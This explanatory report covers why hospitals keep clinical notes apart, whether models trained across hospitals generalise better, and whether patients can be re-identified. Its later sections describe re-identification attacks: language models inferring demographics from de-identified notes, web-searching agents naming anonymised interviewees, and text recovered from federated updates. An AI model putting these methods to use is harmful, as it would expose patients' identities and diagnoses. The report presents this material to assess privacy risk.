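The Stanford blog post is based on *Waiting for data* (Mello, Triantis and colleagues, 2020), which drew on interviews with the university officials who negotiate these agreements. It concluded that inefficient procedures, incomplete information, unresponsive researchers and suppliers with little reason to share may cause more delay than lawyers' disagreements do. According to Research Professional News' *Inefficiencies in crafting data use agreements are a bigger problem than ‘overlawyering’*, the 59 officials surveyed named slow replies from researchers and their own workload as the two biggest barriers. The officials had an obvious interest in not blaming themselves, so researchers would probably have given different answers. The officials also mostly saw the process from the recipient's side.

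Mello told Times Higher Education (2020) that some researchers cancelled projects because their universities could not provide the security companies demanded even for very low-risk data. Much of the remaining time went to renegotiating fairly standard terms.

Stark, Schorr and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 German experts, six of them from healthcare providers, for *Benefits and risks of health data reuse for healthcare providers*. The experts said the hospitals and practices that hold the data mainly fear misleading analyses, questionable uses such as marketing, liability for what a recipient does, and exposure of poor care. One interviewee said many doctors were afraid that research would uncover things "they aren't doing well". Unclear law worried the interviewees because it left providers unsure whether they would be liable. Most interviewees had links to data-sharing projects, so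 hospitals with no such experience may be warier still.

People who build federated networks report both legal and institutional obstacles. One of the 19 experts interviewed for *Anonymization, accountability, and access* (Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani, 2026) pointed out that five institutions in five European countries have five legal frameworks to consider. Another had expected connecting the hospitals to cause trouble, but the lawyers spent the most time on who could use the central system and who was responsible for it. Peltonen and Chomutare report that lawyers in the Nordic-Baltic network saw federated learning mainly as a way to distribute liability.

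### "Available on reasonable request"

Kayira and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about notes. They reviewed 226 cancer studies and concluded that restricted access is the main barrier. Only 28 of the studies used public notes or published their own. Another 37 listed their notes as available "on reasonable request", and 128 included no statement about access.

Researchers who ask for clinical notes listed as "available on reasonable request" often get no reply or face long negotiations. The phrase satisfies journals that want a data access statement, but it doesn't oblige the hospital to agree. The person who receives the email may also have no authority to release the notes.

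The review states its conclusion more firmly than its figures support. The abstract says restricted access was the most common complaint, reported in 39 studies, but the detailed table lists the same number under "single institution corpus". A team concerned that it used only one hospital's notes may never have asked another hospital for access. The count is therefore good evidence that researchers find their data too narrow, but weaker evidence that anyone refused them access.

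Kayira and colleagues write that access to records is restricted by privacy law, incompatible systems, and extra rules that institutions add to limit disclosure and liability. They don't estimate how much each contributes. The extra rules are a response to legal risk, but a hospital chooses how strict to make them.

### Who pays and who gains

A hospital that shares its notes bears most of the cost if something goes wrong, while the benefits of a better model are spread widely. Suppose that adding one hospital's notes to a shared model improves care by an amount worth $50,000 at each of 20 hospitals, or $1 million in all, and that the hospital sees a 1% chance of a breach that would cost it $10 million. The total benefit is ten times the expected cost of $100,000, but the hospital that supplies the notes gains only $50,000 of it, so it declines and would do best by using the model without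 contributing.

Indemnity can move the expected cost to the recipient but can't remove it, which helps explain why negotiators get stuck on it.

Records also have commercial value. HIPAA lets a hospital sell properly de-identified notes, so giving them to a neighbouring hospital may weaken its position with a company that would pay for them. The two hospitals may also compete for the same patients. Stark and colleagues' interviewees mentioned the loss of sensitive business information, and patients leaving after reports of poor care. Notes are riskier here than diagnosis codes, because a doctor's account of a delayed diagnosis can reveal far more. Several interviewees thought hospitals should have to accept exposure of real failings because patients benefit from it. That is a good argument for requiring hospitals to share, but it won't get them to share voluntarily.

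### Three cases from autumn 2026

Recent events have given hospital lawyers more reasons for caution. In October, Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded patient data to an unapproved AI tool. It investigated and offered credit monitoring (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*).

Weill Cornell Medicine in New York disclosed on 5 November that people it did not name had entered patient information into AI tools for radiology research. They did so without patients' permission and against its privacy policies. The information included medical record numbers, dates and diagnoses, but no names, addresses or social security numbers, according to Stempniak's *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*. Weill Cornell said it had found no evidence of misuse. It suspended the research, asked for the data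 to be deleted and gave staff more training.

The third case is a lawsuit whose claims are unproven. Parents accuse Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio of recording conversations with clinicians through Abridge, a tool that drafts notes from audio. They allege that the recordings went to Abridge's servers, where the company used them to improve its products, and that the hospital did not get proper consent. The parent who first sued says nobody mentioned that the tool was on. The hospital told Van Alstin (*Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*) that it strongly disputes the allegations and uses secure tools that comply with HIPAA.

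None of these cases involved two hospitals exchanging notes under an agreement. At Johns Hopkins and Weill Cornell, people bypassed the institution's rules, so we can learn little from these cases about the risk of a project that follows the rules. They do show that when data end up in the wrong place, the hospital has to write to the patients and defend the lawsuit, even if the data went to someone else's computer. An official who approves a research request takes on some of that risk and gets little credit if the model turns out well.

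### Different results under the same law

HIPAA is not what keeps records apart, since Epic has pooled records from hundreds of health systems, nearly all of them American, in its Cosmos database. Most of the cancer studies used notes from a single institution, even though the majority were also American and subject to the same law.

Cosmos members join under common rules, so two hospitals need not negotiate with each other for every study, as they would with one-off requests. Cosmos also limits use of the pool to contributors, so a hospital has to share its records to benefit. In the example above, if all 20 hospitals contribute and only contributors may use the model, each gains $1 million for an expected cost of $100,000.

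A smaller American scheme has also replaced separate negotiations with standing terms. HealthShare Exchange's *Consent Waived Medical Records Research Use Case and DUA* (2024) sets out one agreement for research on its members' records. Outside researchers must work through an academic or research institution that has signed it. Members are told in advance about any study that could use their data and can opt out. A hospital that doesn't respond is therefore included, rather than in effect refusing as it would by ignoring an emailed request.

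The comparison with Cosmos has a serious weakness, because Cosmos supplied coded events for training, while the cancer studies used notes, which are harder to de-identify. The law could therefore be a small obstacle for codes and a large one for notes.

The law isn't an absolute obstacle, even for notes. The Boston hospital behind MIMIC shares its notes with researchers under HIPAA. Kayira and colleagues describe how researchers in Denmark, under stricter European law, can work on rigorously de-identified notes inside secure environments. Neither example proves that other hospitals could do this easily. The Boston team has worked on its data for many years and still leaves out the social history.

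In the United States, coded records stay separate mostly because of choices institutions make. Those choices probably explain much of the separation of notes too, although a hospital reluctant to share them can credibly cite uncertainty about what counts as adequately de-identified text. The law matters more in Europe, especially when a project crosses borders.

### What each remedy would change

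Template contracts would help most where both hospitals are willing. They save lawyers from rewriting the same clauses, which is why Mello and colleagues recommended a universal template. Chicago Booth's *Computational Medicine Legal Accelerator* aims to speed up such agreements for machine-learning researchers. But US institutions already have a widely used template, and a busy or unwilling hospital may still not reply. A template for training would also need standard terms on who may keep the trained model.

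Lawmakers could instead protect hospitals from liability if they meet a stated standard for de-identifying notes, such as a maximum rate of missed names in an audited sample. This would help a lot if hospitals refuse to share records because the law is unclear. It would also help if they fear lawsuits, but not if they want to keep their records from competitors. Patients would bear more of the losses from mistakes, so lawmakers would have to decide who compensates someone whose name is missed. In Sweden, protection from liability would not be enough, because the law itself limits sharing between regions.

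Public money could ease the workload by paying for negotiators, de-identification and the coordinators who, in Taylor and colleagues' experience, keep a project legal despite inadequate funding. It could also compensate hospitals for the risk they take, which in the example would require a little over $50,000. The British government plans a national Health Data Research Service, but Taylor and colleagues expect it to take several years. They want simpler forms in the meantime, having seen the forms get longer with each new study.

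If a hospital can share its records legally and cheaply but would rather not, only an obligation or a reward is likely to get it to share. The European Health Data Space will require sharing from 2029, and Cosmos already rewards hospitals that share.

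## Do models trained across many hospitals work better?

Getting hospitals to share records is worth the effort only if it produces better models. The evidence so far suggests that training across hospitals helps a lot at hospitals with few records but very little at those with many. Most of this evidence comes from coded events rather than clinical notes, and few studies separate the benefit of including more patients from the benefit of including more hospitals.

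### Why a model fails at a new hospital

A model learns whatever helps it predict its training data, including habits specific to one hospital. Suppose social workers at hospital A write "home with services" only after a meeting about a frail patient. Of the patients with that phrase in their notes, 30% return within 30 days, compared with 12% of the others. A model trained there learns to predict a higher risk for patients whose notes contain the phrase. Hospital B's software inserts the same words for everyone who isn't going to a nursing home, and 13% of those patients return. The model would overestimate their risk, and the phrase would no longer help it predict which of them will return.

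Abbreviations cause similar trouble. "MS" may mean multiple sclerosis in one hospital's notes and mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, in another's. Gabriel (2025) points out in *Reply to Wang* that writing styles may differ enough between health systems that a model pretrained on one institution's notes doesn't work on another's.

Some of the loss is only a matter of style. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) describes a model that writes reports on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and compares a version trained at the test site with one trained elsewhere. The overlap in wording with the doctors' own reports fell from 0.557 to 0.359 for the version trained elsewhere, but a score for similarity of meaning fell only from 0.870 to 0.802. Similarity scores like this seldom fall far even when a text is wrong, so the smaller drop probably exaggerates how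 much of the content survived.

Medical event models can fail more abruptly than language models because their vocabulary contains only the codes they were trained on. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) reports that when models from SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, were applied to the Boston records in MIMIC, 69.8% of the events were missing from the models' vocabulary. A language model can break an unfamiliar term into smaller pieces that are in its vocabulary, though it may still misinterpret the term.

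Hospitals also treat and test patients differently, and a hospital's own practices change over time. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied predictions of death for 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, the number of orders changed for two blood tests, one for heart failure and one for blood clots, and AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 12 points. An upgrade to a third test at two other hospitals caused no detectable shift, so it is hard to predict which changes will matter.

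Even the outcome being predicted may mean different things at different hospitals. A hospital that sees only its own records counts a patient who is readmitted elsewhere as not readmitted. A model trained on those labels partly learns which patients have another hospital nearby.

### Readmission at four New York hospitals

*Generalization in Healthcare AI* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an early study, compared one shared model with separate models for each hospital. The team fine-tuned NYUTron's pretrained weights on admission notes from four hospitals in one health system to predict readmission within 30 days, and called the model ClinicLLM. They then fine-tuned a separate copy on each hospital's notes and tested every version on new patients from the second half of 2021.

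| Hospital | Notes for fine-tuning | AUROC, shared model | AUROC, hospital's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 51,545 | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| 3 | 4,502 | 69.9% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 3,451 | 51.2% | 57.2% |

Rahman and colleagues report that local fine-tuning improved AUROC by 0.25% to 11.74%. Those are relative changes, and they leave out Hospital 1, where the local model did slightly worse. The absolute gains were 0.2, 1.7 and 6.0 AUROC points. The largest was at Hospital 4, where the score rose from no better than guessing to a level still too low to be useful. The local models' risk estimates were also closer to the real readmission rates at three of the four hospitals, and no worse at the other.

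The shared model's failure at Hospital 4 may have less to do with the hospital than the table suggests. The model scored 70.9% there on notes picked at random from the training years, and failed only on new patients in later months. Something may have changed at the hospital in 2021, or the random test may have been too easy because some patients in it had other notes in the training set.

Extra notes from sister hospitals did not reliably help the two small ones. The team searched the whole system for notes that resembled those of Hospitals 3 and 4, which gave each more than 100,000 notes for fine-tuning. Scores rose by about 4 points on the random test but fell to 67.9% and 50.0% on later patients. For this task, a few thousand local notes worked better than a hundred thousand similar ones from elsewhere. However, all four hospitals had supplied training data, so the study provides no direct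 evidence about hospitals outside the system.

### The source of a reported 20% drop

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a more alarming figure in *A Federated and Parameter-Efficient Framework for Large Language Model Training in Medicine*, the current version of the Fed-MedLoRA paper. To show why hospitals should train together, they write that a language model fine-tuned locally to predict hospital admission lost more than 20% of its accuracy on outside patients.

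Their source for the 20% figure is the Toronto study, which doesn't support it. Subasri and colleagues tested a small neural network on laboratory and administrative data. They didn't test a language model or predict admissions, and performance fell by 20 points or more only in particular groups of patients. The sentence may have been meant to cite ClinicLLM, whose score at Hospital 4 was 22.4 points below its overall 73.6%. But ClinicLLM was predicting readmission, Hospital 4 had supplied training notes, and most of the fall appeared between two test periods. The 20% figure is not a usable estimate of how much performance a model loses when it moves to another hospital. NYU's later model, Lang1, scored only about a point lower on readmission in Boston than a version fine-tuned there.

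### Starting from another hospital's model

A hospital can benefit from other hospitals' records without pooling data by adapting a model already trained on them. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, tested this with a medical event model pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford patient records. On eight prediction tasks in the SickKids and Boston data, they compared it with models trained on local patients using gradient boosting, a standard method that combines many small decision trees.

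The adapted Stanford model only matched gradient boosting with all the local labels, but did 13% better with few labels. When the team also continued pretraining the model on local records, it needed fewer than 1% of the training examples to match gradient boosting trained on all of them. Continued pretraining was 60% to 90% more sample-efficient than training the same kind of model from scratch on local records.

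Transfer from Stanford to Columbia University's medical centre in New York worked less well. *FoMoH* (2025) took a different Stanford model and fitted only the last step, which turns the model's output into a prediction, on Columbia patients. It did worse than the same kind of model pretrained at Columbia, and worse than models built for each task. Columbia's records averaged 118.4 distinct events a year, compared with 28.6 at Stanford. A model pretrained on sparse records could easily misclassify an ordinary Columbia patient as very sick, and this one had no further pretraining on Columbia's records to correct for the difference.

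*PULSE-ICU* (2025) reports similar results for intensive care. Without fine-tuning, a model trained on the Boston data reached an AUROC of only about 65% on outside datasets. After fine-tuning on 30% of a dataset's patients, it beat models trained from scratch in every case except eICU, a collection from many American hospitals that is large enough for the earlier training on Boston data to matter less.

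Each of these models was pretrained at a single institution. The results are a good argument for publishing model weights, but we can't tell from them whether the Stanford model would have worked better at other hospitals if 20 hospitals had contributed to its pretraining.

### Pooling three health systems' intensive care records

The most useful comparison comes from Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*. The team had permission to put the records in one place and measure the gain from pooling them, which federated projects usually can't do. They used the records of 122,251 patients from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and the Boston hospital. Experts had already converted these records to a common format.

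A medical event model with 77 million parameters converted data from each patient's first 24 hours into a list of numbers. A simple regression used those numbers to predict twelve later outcomes, such as death, mechanical ventilation or dangerously low potassium. The table gives the average AUROC for the version of the model trained for five passes through the data.

| Records used for training | Tested in Chicago | Tested at Northwestern | Tested in Boston |
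|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago (22,000 patients in all) | 80.1% | 79.6% | 78.1% |
| Northwestern (65,756) | 77.6% | 80.9% | 79.0% |
| Boston (34,495) | 78.4% | 78.4% | 82.1% |
| All three pooled | 80.5% | 81.8% | 82.4% |

Models lost 2.5 points on average when moved to another health system. Pooling records raised scores by only 0.6 points over what each system achieved alone. For Chicago, joining a pool more than five times the size of its own records would have added 0.4 points, which is well within the margin of error.

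Even that gain may come partly from longer training. Pooling added 1.3 points when models were trained for one pass through the data, but one pass through a larger dataset also means more updates to the model. With five passes, the local models received more updates and the gap halved.

When moved to another hospital, the event model seems to lose much less performance than gradient boosting (2.5 points versus an average of 7.9). But the comparison may favour the event model, because Burkhart and colleagues appear to have fitted its final regressions on the receiving hospital's own outcomes, while they moved the gradient boosting models without refitting them. A hospital with no labelled outcomes could therefore lose more than 2.5 points with the event model.

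Federated training came close to pooling, so it also gained little. In the single-pass version, the better averaging method scored 1.0 to 1.9 points below the pooled model. Compared with each system's own model, it scored 0.1 points higher in Chicago, 0.2 lower at Northwestern and 0.8 lower in Boston. FedAdam, a more elaborate way of combining the updates, scored 13 to 17 points below the pooled model, so a careless choice of method could lower scores far more than federation could raise them. Five to ten exchanges gave nearly all of the benefit.

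A federated model is more useful to a hospital that has just begun collecting data. The team cut down the local training sets and compared the resulting models with a federated model trained only at the other two systems. The federated model generally performed better when the local training sets were smallest. Local models matched it at roughly 3,000 patients, with some variation by hospital and measure. An intensive care unit that admits 500 suitable patients a year would need six years to reach that number, and until then it would do better with the federated model.

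A larger pool produced gains of about the same size. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* combined about 298,000 intensive care and hospital stays from seven datasets in the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. Pooling raised average AUROC from 77.6% to 78.8% when the researchers turned the records into English text, but lowered it from 78.0% to 77.4% when they used 48 variables matched by hand. The best average with pooling was 0.8 points higher than the best without it. Pooling itself may account for less than that, because the researchers saved the version of the pooled model that did best on each dataset's validation patients, so the hospitals did not all get the same model.

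### What the studies of notes add

Training across hospitals might help more with notes than with codes, because notes vary more, but there is less evidence on notes. *The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health* (2023) describes a competition to extract social circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from clinical text. The best system had an F1 of 0.774 on notes from a health system that had supplied no training data. When teams could also train on notes from that health system, the best score was 0.889. Adding these local notes closed most of the gap to 0.901, the winning score in the main task, where training and test notes came from the same source.

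In a small test within the Fed-MedLoRA experiments, adding a third source of notes to the pooled training data did not improve performance on outside notes. Li and colleagues trained one model on two sources and another on three, then tested both on the i2b2 notes, which neither had seen. The third source, a practice in Texas, increased the number of labelled entities by 61%, but F1 on the i2b2 notes fell from 0.863 to 0.852 for entities and from 0.746 to 0.745 for relations.

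One explanation is that adding Texas notes made the training set less like the i2b2 test notes, some of which come from the same Boston hospital as part of the training data. The result could also be due to chance, since only 65 documents were added. Both studies concern fine-tuning on labelled notes, so they don't show whether pretraining on millions of unlabelled notes from many health systems would give a better model than pretraining on the same number from one.

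### More data, more variety or a closer match

In Burkhart and colleagues' study, pooling Chicago's data with data from two other health systems increases the number of training patients more than fivefold and reduces Chicago's share of them from 100% to 18%. Adding patients and health systems should help, while reducing Chicago's share should hurt, so the 0.4-point difference is the net effect of all three changes.

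Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, give a simplified formula for the harmful part. Suppose a hospital's own n₁ notes differ from its future patients by a distance d₁, and n₂ notes from elsewhere differ from them by d₂. The combined training set then differs by

(n₁ × d₁ + n₂ × d₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

With 10,000 local notes at a distance of 0.1 and 30,000 outside notes at 0.5, the average distance is (1,000 + 15,000)/40,000 = 0.4. Adding the outside notes gives the model four times as many examples, which reduces errors due to chance, but most of the examples now describe other hospitals' patients. Real distances don't combine this simply, and for the measures that Shen and colleagues consider, this average is an upper limit on the combined distance.

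One study used intensive care records to test how adding data from any of 11 other hospitals affected predictions of deaths at one hospital. Some additions improved the predictions and some made them worse. The study recommends using a small sample to measure how much each candidate's records differ from the hospital's own, then adding the most similar data first.

Results were similar at the Toronto hospitals. Training on all seven raised AUROC by about 4 points at both academic and community hospitals. Pretraining on community hospitals alone worked at least as well for those hospitals, raising AUROC by about 5 points. Adding more community data steadily worsened predictions for the academic hospitals.

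Besides resemblance, scores depend on how easy a hospital's patients are to predict. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned ClinicLLM on equal numbers of notes from its two largest hospitals, and the scores at Hospital 1 were still higher. Comparing two hospitals' models can therefore mislead even if the training sets are the same size.

An experiment could separate the causes by varying one at a time. Epic's scaling study for Curiosity varied the amount of data but not the number of health systems. A fuller design for clinical notes could look like this.

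| Question | Tokens of notes | Hospitals supplying them | How the hospitals are chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does more data help? | 0.1, 1 and 10 billion | 10 | At random |
| Does more variety help? | 1 billion | 1, 10 and 100 | At random |
| Does a closer match help? | 1 billion | 10 | The 10 most like the test hospital, 10 at random, the 10 least like it |

In the second row, the model trained on 100 hospitals trains on only 10 million tokens from each. If it still does better at a new hospital than the model trained on one, the improvement comes from the variety of hospitals. A single hospital could resemble the test hospital by chance, so the researchers would have to repeat the comparison with many different single hospitals and average the results.

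The models also need to be the same size and train for the same number of steps, on notes from the same years and with the same mix of types, such as admission notes and discharge summaries. None of the training notes can come from the test hospitals. The researchers should also test each model after fine-tuning on, say, 0, 300 and 3,000 labelled local notes, because an advantage that disappears after 300 matters little to a hospital that could label that many in a month.

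The answer would affect which of the four responses to data silos a hospital should choose. If only the amount of data matters, a system as large as NYU Langone can train alone and publish the result. If variety matters, even large systems have good reason to pool their data or use federation. If a close match matters most, a children's hospital should look for other children's hospitals instead of joining the biggest pool. From the Toronto and New York results, I would guess that a close match matters most for fine-tuning and that variety is more important in pretraining, but nobody has run the experiment on notes.

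### Who is missing from the data

Large teaching hospitals supplied most of the records in these studies. The Toronto study also included two community hospitals, and its models worked well when moved from academic to community hospitals but not in the other direction. This is mildly encouraging for smaller hospitals, which are more likely to receive a model than to supply one. But both community hospitals were in or around Toronto, so they don't represent rural hospitals, which may have no specialist to write detailed notes.

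Clinical language models work less well for patients whose notes are not in English. Bazoge and colleagues attributed some of their model's errors on French notes to its use of a tokenizer designed mainly for English. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and one designed for English tends to split French words into more fragments, each less meaningful. In the study of seven datasets, pooling raised AUROC by 0.5 to 0.9 points at the Dutch, Swiss and Austrian hospitals, about as much as at most of the American ones. Translating the records into English worked slightly better than using a multilingual model. These records were short table entries, many already partly in English, and Dutch and German are closely related to English, so full notes in Finnish or Korean would be a much harder test.

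A model's measured performance can differ more between groups of patients than it has improved from pooling data across hospitals. ClinicLLM's AUROC was 80.8% for patients aged 18 to 35 and 64.8% for those over 60. It was 76.4% for patients with private insurance and 65.2% for those with government insurance, a group that overlaps heavily with the elderly. It was 58.1% for patients with the most severe combinations of chronic disease.

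Older patients had more notes in the training set than any other age group, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the weaker result for them. The result is weaker partly because the measure is based on ranking pairs of patients. Ranking a frail 85-year-old above a healthy 25-year-old is easy, but there are no such pairs when all the patients are old. Still, doctors get the least help with the patients who return most often, and more notes from similar hospitals may not change that.

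Differences by race were smaller where there was enough data to judge, with scores of 72.7% for White patients and 71.7% for Black patients. The score for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders was 57.8%, but the training set had only 704 of their notes. One New York health system will never have many more, so records from other hospitals could help most with this group. The benefit would depend on which hospitals joined, because Shen and colleagues found that adding sources can lower a model's performance for the group it already serves worst.

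Information missing from the notes has a similar effect. In the competition on social circumstances, systems were less accurate at identifying homelessness and drug use than abstinence or living with family. A hospital that relied on these systems to direct help would overlook more of the people who need it.

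## Can patients be identified from de-identified notes or trained models?

Patients can sometimes be identified from de-identified notes or trained models. De-identification software misses some names, a note without any names can still fit only one person, and a model trained on patient records can repeat passages from them. The risk depends on who can access the notes or the model and what they already know about the patient. Training across hospitals seems to improve models only modestly, so a hospital has good reason to estimate the risk before joining.

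### How well software removes identifiers

De-identification programs combine several methods. Rules catch identifiers with a regular format, such as telephone numbers, and lists catch common names and towns. A neural network trained on labelled notes uses the surrounding words to distinguish "Dr Parkinson", which it should delete, from "Parkinson's disease", which it should keep. General-purpose language models can now do the same job from written instructions. A program inside the hospital can also look up the patient's own name and delete every match. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) reports recall and precision of 98% for a London mental health trust that does this.

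Recall is the share of identifiers removed, and low precision means the software also deleted harmless text. Recent tests used very different notes. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025) had clinicians mark the identifiers in 3,650 radiology and pathology reports from Oxford hospitals. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) used 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) tested a free tool that runs several methods side by side on one workstation and removes whatever any of them flags.

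| Notes | Who or what looked for identifiers | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford reports | A second clinician | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Oxford reports | Microsoft's de-identification service | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| Oxford reports | GPT-4, given ten examples | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| Houston cancer notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| Houston cancer notes | OpenMed, a purpose-built tool | 80.1% | 69.4% |
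| US nursing notes | Burkin's tool, set to miss as little as possible | 98.9% | about 54% |
| US nursing notes | Burkin's tool, set to delete less | 96.5% | 83.2% |

A de-identification program can reach high recall by deleting nearly everything. In the Oxford test, a small Llama model caught 99.0% of the identifiers, but less than a tenth of what it deleted was identifying, and the rest included diagnoses and symptoms. Another small model, Gemma, added made-up injuries and treatment advice, so a clinical model trained on its output would learn false medical histories.

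Extra checking by the same kind of model has not helped much. When Burkin had the language model review its own findings, it rejected about a quarter of the real identifiers. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 setups that used several models or several passes, and none had a higher F1 score than a single pass with good instructions.

Giving the model local knowledge helped more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed abbreviations such as "TCH", for Texas Children's Hospital, and the names of hospital buildings. After the team named these categories in its instructions, these misses fell from 61 to 13. The models also flagged 414 items that the human annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged all 49 to be real identifiers. Recall measured against human labels is therefore probably somewhat overstated, because an identifier the annotators overlooked can't count as a miss.

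De-identification tools that work well on one set of notes also often do poorly on another. Burkin cites a neural network trained on one set of American notes that found only 39% of the names in a collection of nursing notes, while older dictionary programs found 97%. In Oxford, GPT-4's F1 was 0.949 on general pathology reports but 0.672 on X-ray reports of bones and joints. A hospital that relies on a published figure without testing the tool on its own notes takes a considerable risk.

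### What 99% recall leaves behind

Suppose several hospitals pool a million notes with 20 identifiers in each, and their software removes 99% of the identifiers. The number left is

1,000,000 × 20 × 0.01 = 200,000

If a million notes each contained 20 identifiers, de-identification with 99% recall would miss 200,000 identifiers, and with 95% recall it would miss a million. At 99% recall, if the misses fell at random, 18% of the notes would contain at least one missed identifier (1 − 0.99^20). Twenty per note is only an example, since the Oxford reports averaged about five identifiers and the Houston notes about 53.

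Most of the 200,000 missed identifiers would not identify a patient. Of the 6,901 names in the Oxford reports, 31 belonged to patients and almost all the others to staff. In Houston, 72% of the identifiers were dates. If patients' names made up the same share of the missed identifiers as they did of all identifiers in Oxford, about 350 would be patients' names. The real number could be much higher, because discharge summaries and clinic letters probably name patients more often than X-ray reports do. A hospital that removes 99% of the identifiers from a million notes before publishing them should still expect to publish some patients' names next to their diagnoses.

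Hospitals can make identifiers that de-identification misses harder to spot by replacing the ones it catches with invented ones instead of blanks. In MIMIC's notes, every deletion appears as three underscores, so a missed name stands out. If 99 of every 100 names in a note are fake, a reader can't easily tell which one is real. Ford and colleagues cite two studies in which readers found it nearly impossible to pick out the real ones, even when clinicians looked at their own patients' altered notes.

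### Identifying a patient without her name

Medical records with the names removed still contain the events of a patient's life, which may be enough to identify them. The campaign group medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has given birth three times. NHS England removed names and birth dates from the records used to train Foresight but left the dates of events, including each delivery. The group argues that three such dates are almost certainly unique to one woman, and that anyone who recognised them could read every other diagnosis recorded under the same patient code.

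medConfidential did not test this on real records, but rough arithmetic supports it. Suppose 1,600 women give birth in England on the day of her first delivery, and each has a second child on a random day in a period of 1,500 days. On average about one of them would share her second date by chance, and the third date would almost certainly separate the two women. Any friend who goes to the children's birthday parties knows all three dates.

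Shifting the dates protects patients less than it seems to, because the Boston team's method deliberately preserves intervals, including the gaps between births. If each gap can take 1,500 values, two gaps have 2.25 million possible combinations, so in a hospital with 10,000 mothers of three children, a pair of gaps would usually match only one woman.

Notes contain details that structured tables leave out. Ford and colleagues give examples such as living on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift, or leaving prison on a particular date. They also describe a study of a year's discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals, which found that facts such as a divorce or the ages of children rarely identify a patient on their own. The risk rose when researchers could link several records of the same patient. This is a problem for supporters of pooling, who want long linked histories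 because they are better for training.

According to Palacios and colleagues, news reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records in Washington State discharge data that contained no names or addresses. Those data were tables, which contain far less information that could identify a patient than a discharge summary does.

### Language models that search for the patient

Matching notes to people used to take painstaking investigation, and language models make it easier. The most direct test on clinical notes comes from NYU Langone. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cleaned 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients with Philter, a widely used de-identification program. They trained a small language model on the cleaned notes of most of the patients to guess six facts: sex, borough, the year and month of the note, whether the patient's area was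 richer or poorer than average, and whether the insurance was public or private. For patients outside the training set, they searched a database for everyone who matched the guesses and picked one person at random.

The attack succeeded for 0.34% of patients at best. An attacker would get that result if, for example, the guesses led to the right group for 34% of patients and each group had 100 members. Guessing the most common value for every fact succeeded for 0.0091% of patients at best, so the language model made the attack about 37 times as effective.

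Jiang and colleagues calculate that, at a rate of 0.34%, an attacker would correctly identify about 170 patients in a dataset the size of MIMIC-IV. But the attacker would also make about 50,000 wrong guesses, and would need other information to tell which 170 were right. The test also gave the attacker a database of the hospital's whole patient population, which few outsiders have. However, a real attacker could use social media to narrow down the group instead of choosing from it at random, so the team regards its figure as a lower bound.

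They also apply the rate to the 278 million people in American cities and estimate that more than 800,000 are exposed. This estimate is hard to accept because the chance of picking the right person depends on how many others fit the same six facts, and that number grows with the population the attacker has to search.

In the same study, a model could still predict a patient's borough after Philter had removed the addresses, a more troubling result for anyone who relies on deleting identifiers. Its AUROC was 82.8% on the original notes and 78.4% on the cleaned ones. Identifiers that Philter missed may explain part of this, but the model still scored 58.6%, a little better than guessing, from the diagnosis alone. Hospitals can't remove diagnoses without making the notes useless for training.

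AI agents that search the web can check their own guesses, which the NYU attack could not do. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested agents on 822 real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. The researchers had a language model write invented interviews about each person's work, removed the direct identifiers and asked agents to name the speaker. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. When the six strongest agents with web search rated an answer as high-confidence, they were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker would know which answers to trust.

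Masking names and places did little to stop the agents. In a sample of interviews that the agents had already identified, at least one agent still succeeded with 85.3% after masking. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the average accuracy, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. In clinical notes, false details would be an obvious problem if they changed any medical information.

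None of these people were patients, and the Reddit users had all posted a good deal about themselves online. Wen and Li also tested 1,250 real anonymised interviews with people who hadn't been chosen for their public profile, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Most patients have no web page that mentions their illness. The danger is greater for someone like Ellen Marsh, the invented head teacher, whose job will have put her in the local news. Clinicians record jobs, hobbies and family events because they matter for care, and these are the details a search engine can find.

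### What federated updates give away

The updates that hospitals send out in federated learning can reveal some of the text in their notes. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which researchers recovered words and sentences from the updates of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In one case, a single update revealed substantial portions of the training text.

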